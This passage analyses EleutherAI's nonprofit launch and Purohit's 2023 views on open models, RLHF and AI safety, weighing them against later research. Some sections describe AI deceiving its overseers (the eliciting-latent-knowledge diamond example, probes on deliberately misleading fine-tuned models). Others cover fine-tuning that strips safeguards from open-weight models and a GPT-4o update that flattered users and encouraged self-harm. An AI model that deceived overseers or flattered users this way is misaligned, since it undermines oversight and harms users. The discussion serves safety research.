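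Volunteers also tend to avoid dull work, and Leahy had concluded that nobody can make them do it without pay. Stella Biderman saw a related problem in EleutherAI teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Biderman had offers from companies but wanted to stay in open-source AI, and spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit research institute.

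The first step was to bring research back to the server. Biderman opened a public channel for Pythia, persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects there too, and helped contributors find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had hired away some of EleutherAI's volunteers, provided much of the support for this and so helped keep the group going.

The institute became public in early March 2023. Wiggers (2023) covered the launch for TechCrunch on 2 March in *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*. The Decoder also lists CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, as funders. Purohit told The NonProfit Times by email that being a nonprofit suited EleutherAI's image better than being a company would, and that it had allowed the group to take money from Hugging Face, Stability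 AI and others.

EleutherAI announced that Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Purohit would run the institute. According to The Decoder, Biderman was executive director and head of research, Huebner was head of alignment, and Purohit was head of engineering. The NonProfit Times calls Purohit "Chief Engineer", presumably a loose version of the same title. Neither outlet describes his duties.

The post was not Purohit's main job, at least at first. In late March, Rutt introduced Purohit as EleutherAI's head of engineering whose day job was at Stability AI, so one of the institute's three leaders worked for one of its funders. The announcement said that more than twenty regular contributors were now "working full-time doing research", which The Decoder took to mean that the institute would have at least twenty full-time employees. But EleutherAI had not said who was paying them, and Stability AI was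 apparently paying Purohit.

The two jobs had somewhat different aims. EleutherAI explained in its announcement that many others were now releasing large models, which left it free to study how models work. Huebner's May 2023 plan for EleutherAI, *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, put interpretability first. Under the plan, the institute would take on only projects it believed would not increase the risk of an AI catastrophe overall, and would check this even for projects meant to improve safety. At Stability AI, Purohit was training models that were meant to match ChatGPT. He saw the new suite as useful for research as well. There is no published account of whether the institute assessed it against Huebner's condition.

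### The question of a board seat

Some descriptions of Purohit mention a seat on EleutherAI's board. According to the 2023 announcement, the three leaders would run the institute "with guidance from a board of directors" that would include Leahy and Colin Raffel, a researcher at the University of North Carolina. This suggests that the leaders and the board were separate groups. It does not rule out a seat for Purohit, though, because "include" allows for other members and Biderman seems to have been both a leader and a board member.

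The evidence for 2024 is better, because Siviq, a website that republishes American nonprofits' tax returns, has a copy of EleutherAI's return for that year. The return reports three voting board members, two of them independent, and lists Raffel and Mostaque as "Board Member". The third is almost certainly Biderman, who is listed as executive director. Such returns must name everyone who served as a director during the year, paid or unpaid, and this one does not name Purohit. With only three seats, a director is unlikely to have been left out by mistake.

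This is weak evidence about 2023. Leahy, whom EleutherAI had announced as a future director, is not in the 2024 return either, so the board may have changed in between. LittleSis, a public database of links between influential people and organizations, lists Biderman, Mostaque and Leahy as EleutherAI's leadership. It leaves out Purohit, but also Raffel, who was certainly a director, so the omission means little. The institute's 2023 tax return would show who sat on its first board. No known document puts Purohit on the board in any year, and the claim may come from people confusing the three leaders with the directors.

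### After 2023

Purohit has since left the institute's leadership, though it is not clear when. In December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page listed thirteen people, including Biderman as executive director but neither Purohit nor Huebner. The list may be incomplete, because EleutherAI says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, but a head of engineering is unlikely to be missing from it. Nobody listed has that title. The closest is Quentin Anthony, head of high-performance computing, who had the same technical credits as Purohit on the Pythia paper.

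The 2024 tax return already lists Anthony as "Lead Engineer". That might mean Purohit had left by then, but an organization can have both a lead engineer and a head of engineering. Purohit's absence from the return's list of staff doesn't show whether Purohit had left, because the list includes employees below the top level only if they are among the best paid.

The role therefore ended sometime between the end of March 2023 and December 2026. There is no known announcement of Purohit's departure from EleutherAI or Stability AI. There is also no confirmed later employer, and no confirmed research paper after the 2023 study on predicting memorization.

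## Public views on open models and AI safety

Purohit's known public statements also stop in 2023, and only two of them cover open models and AI safety in any detail. These are the interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Currents 087*, 24 March 2023) and the email to The NonProfit Times from around the time of the institute's launch that month. They may not reflect Purohit's later views.

### Who should control powerful models

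In the interview, Purohit called language models perhaps the most interesting technology in any industry and disliked the prospect of a couple of organizations locking it away. Purohit argued that people could quickly learn to train these models, so there was no reason not to build them in the open. Purohit believed everyone should have the technology because it was both powerful and within reach.

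Purohit also argued that OpenAI could ruin some startups by changing its terms, because they had built most of their product on its models. OpenAI already prohibited customers from training their own models on its models' output. He saw this rule as a desperate attempt to protect a business with no lasting advantage, since others also had money and could train large models once they knew how.

The business argument is stronger. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does later. But a model's power is a poor reason to give it to everyone, because that power also increases the harm a malicious user can do. Free weights don't make everyone equal either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

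In the email, Purohit credited EleutherAI with making researchers at other labs "more open to open sourcing their research", because its example helped them persuade executives that openness brings good publicity. Purohit did not name any of these labs. In the interview, Purohit complained that OpenAI was becoming less open. Purohit said that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, gave in after a backlash, and then published less about each new model as the models became good enough to make money.

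This account of GPT-2 is too simple. In its announcement, quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane describes what followed as a "staged release" of gradually more capable versions from February to November 2019.

Purohit's suspicion about motives has more support. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. But OpenAI later returned to open weights with gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) puts that model's downloads at over 3 million a month.

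### What counts as open

Purohit gave Meta some credit for LLaMA, the language models it released in February 2023, but considered the release incomplete. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and someone soon leaked them publicly. According to Purohit, Meta did not publish the training code, the details of the architecture or the hyperparameters, so outsiders could run the models but not train their own version. Stability AI's StableLM also fell short of this standard on its release day.

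Purohit was right about the training code but wrong about the rest. Meta's paper on LLaMA gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch size, and lists the sources of the training data with their proportions. In April 2023, a group led by the company Together used that list to build a public imitation of the dataset. Purohit also said that Meta's terms ruled out fine-tuning, but they allowed it for non-commercial research.

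Openness about training data matters for safety research as well as for copying models. Casper and colleagues write that attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed. The studies of memorization in Pythia were possible only because EleutherAI had released the training data and its order.

Purohit also wanted this kind of openness because nobody understood why language models worked. Deep learning was like alchemy, with useful recipes but no theory behind them. Purohit thought the large labs were better at training models, but that anyone who had read a few papers knew as much as they did about why the models worked. This goes a little too far. The GPT-NeoX-20B paper (Black et al.), which Purohit co-authored, cites several studies that had already worked out parts of what happens inside transformers, including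 one from Anthropic, though none came close to explaining a whole model.

### RLHF and guardrails

Purohit explained RLHF with a joke then popular on Twitter, in which a newly trained language model is an alien monster with many eyes and tentacles, and RLHF is a smiley mask that its makers put on it. RLHF makes the model do what the user asks instead of only continuing the text it is given, and Purohit thought a finished product needed this and some guardrails. But he also thought that researchers didn't know what the model had learned in the first place, and that RLHF changed it further in ways they didn't understand.

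Purohit's other objection was political. He accused OpenAI of using RLHF to build its own beliefs into a model, calling the result alignment, and then blaming the model for any bias. In RLHF, the language model learns from a second model trained to predict people's ratings, so a company's instructions to the raters can influence what the language model says about politics.

RLHF can have this effect, but a political slant doesn't prove that anyone intended it. It can also come from the original training text or the raters' opinions.

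Purohit's evidence was also partly wrong. Purohit said that OpenAI had hired people in Ghana for $2 an hour to produce data for RLHF. The workers whose pay caused a scandal in January 2023, after a TIME investigation, were in Kenya. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, so Purohit was about right on the pay. But they labeled descriptions of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for a filter that detects such text, which is not an example of raters teaching a model political opinions.

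When Rutt pointed out that users could leave the mask off, Purohit agreed, and treated the choice as a matter of which version they would rather talk to. This overlooks the people a user might harm. A company can keep guardrails on a product it runs itself, but anyone who has a model's weights can switch off separate filters and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues.

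### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the email, Purohit was most excited about research on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it internally represents as true. Purohit expected this research to make large models more reliable to use, "even when they become capable enough to trick/lie to humans".

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in a 2021 report. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have tracked the theft, so its internal state represents the diamond as gone, while the owners still see a diamond on the screen.

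Suppose the owners trained the system to answer questions about the diamond by rewarding answers that looked right to them. The system could have learned either to report what its internal state represents or to predict what a person watching the screen would believe. Both methods give the same answers whenever the owners can see what is going on, so both earn the same reward. The answers differ only when something fools the owners, which is when a true answer matters most.

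RLHF has the same weakness, because people can only reward what seems right to them. This is why Purohit wrote that extracting latent knowledge was quite different from telling ChatGPT to answer truthfully. Asking a model to explain its reasoning may not help either. Black and colleagues warn that a model's written "internal monologue" can become completely detached from how it reaches a decision.

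Researchers can instead look for the answer inside the model. The simplest tool is a linear probe. As the model processes a statement, the researchers record its internal state as a list of numbers, h, and calculate

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where they have chosen the weights w and the constant b to give the right results for statements they already know to be true or false. They can then try the probe on statements they can't check. The difficulty from the diamond example returns here, because a probe that has picked up what people believe will also be right about all the known statements.

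In late 2023, researchers at EleutherAI tested probes on models they had fine-tuned to give wrong answers in certain contexts. The probes could usually recover the right answer from the model's internal state. This is encouraging, but the questions were simple and the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so it is weaker evidence about a model that has learned to deceive people without anyone intending it. In its May 2023 plan, EleutherAI was also a little more cautious than Purohit, writing only that the problem seemed to capture at least part of a core difficulty in alignment.

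Probing requires access to a model's internal state, which OpenAI did not give its customers. Probing is therefore Purohit's best safety argument for open models, though the connection is not explicit in either statement.

### The safety case for release

Black and colleagues expected GPT-NeoX-20B to help researchers outside the large labs study the dangers of language models, and pointed to several papers that earlier open releases had made possible. They argued that small models would not be enough because some abilities appear only in larger ones. In the interview, Purohit put the threshold for learning from examples in the prompt at about 6 billion parameters. The paper's contribution statement credits the section on alignment to Leo Gao, Connor Leahy, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell, so that section's wording isn't evidence of Purohit's own views.

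They also rejected the idea that keeping models private prevents harm. They argued that the companies and governments that can afford to train large models are far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. They noted that the people who wanted to withhold models were not proposing to give up using them. Purohit made a similar point in the interview, asking why OpenAI would train a future model at all if it considered the model too dangerous to exist.

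EleutherAI had argued in an earlier post, *why release a large language model*, that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. EleutherAI expected well-funded actors to build their own, and the most dangerous 1 percent of actors to cause over 99 percent of the harm. The percentages are guesses, and the argument assumes that the most dangerous people can afford to train a model, when some may have the skill to misuse one but not the millions of dollars to make it.

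The argument for release had limits. EleutherAI wrote in the same post that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", above all that the leading labs already had better models. Leahy has since insisted that EleutherAI, at least under his leadership, only wanted to release some models in some situations, and that it delayed or withheld some of its discoveries because they could be dangerous. Purohit mentioned no such limit in the interview, but Rutt didn't ask about one.

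Those circumstances have changed. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and developers of those closed models say their systems are approaching critical levels of risk. An open model can now be behind the leaders and still be dangerous. Individuals have also done more harm than was expected in the 2022 argument. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

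A developer also cannot take back an open model. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, because users have their own copies.

Tse and colleagues are more favourable to open release. They see no substantial evidence that it makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems, so they leave this risk out of their framework for now. Some of them work for Z.AI, which releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the question. But Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before an open release, because developers will have little control afterwards.

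### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

EleutherAI still releases models, but it now also develops safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. One approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which changes the underlying model, the "monster" in Purohit's joke, rather than the "mask" over it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering text related to biological weapons out of training data. The team, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with the same design as Pythia 6.9B on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for blocklisted terms, and about 92 percent of documents passed. In the strictest version, the team removed all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and put harmless ones back. The classifier took less than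 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering lasted more than ten times longer than the best of these safeguards, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

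This is a real improvement, but an attacker could go further. By the usual rule of thumb, the longest attack took

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 30 hours on a single GPU at the speed that GPT-NeoX-20B's GPUs reached. Finding enough of the right text may be harder than paying for the computing. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and none of the defences the team tried could withstand fine-tuning and such prompts together.

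*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both report that filtering has roughly a tenfold advantage over safeguards added later. They probably rely on this same experiment, so they don't confirm it independently. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that filtering may remove useful abilities.

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. A paper by Casper and colleagues, whose first two authors also led the filtering experiment, cites a study in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for tendencies such as toxicity. It is also unclear how to apply it to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

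### Purohit's forecasts

Purohit expected GPT-5 in about March 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025, almost a year and a half later.

Purohit's forecast for video was more accurate. He expected the field to move from images to video and open models to become very capable at generating it, and joked that by 2025 or 2026 a new Martin Scorsese might emerge from someone's basement. Casper and colleagues call 2025 a major year for open video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.1, released that February, could generate a clip of about five seconds from a written description.

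Purohit was also right that open models would catch up with the ChatGPT of early 2023, but he underestimated how much training this would take. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a good test of his prediction because it closely matched his own plans. Its models had up to 70 billion parameters and were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the chat versions used RLHF. The 70B model scored about 69 percent on MMLU, compared with 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, but did much worse than GPT-3.5 on programming.

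Llama 2's 7B and 13B models were trained on more text than Purohit had thought models of about that size would need to rival ChatGPT, but they scored only about 45 and 55 percent. Meta's 8B Llama 3 reached about 67 percent in April 2024, after training on about 15 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Purohit had thought necessary.
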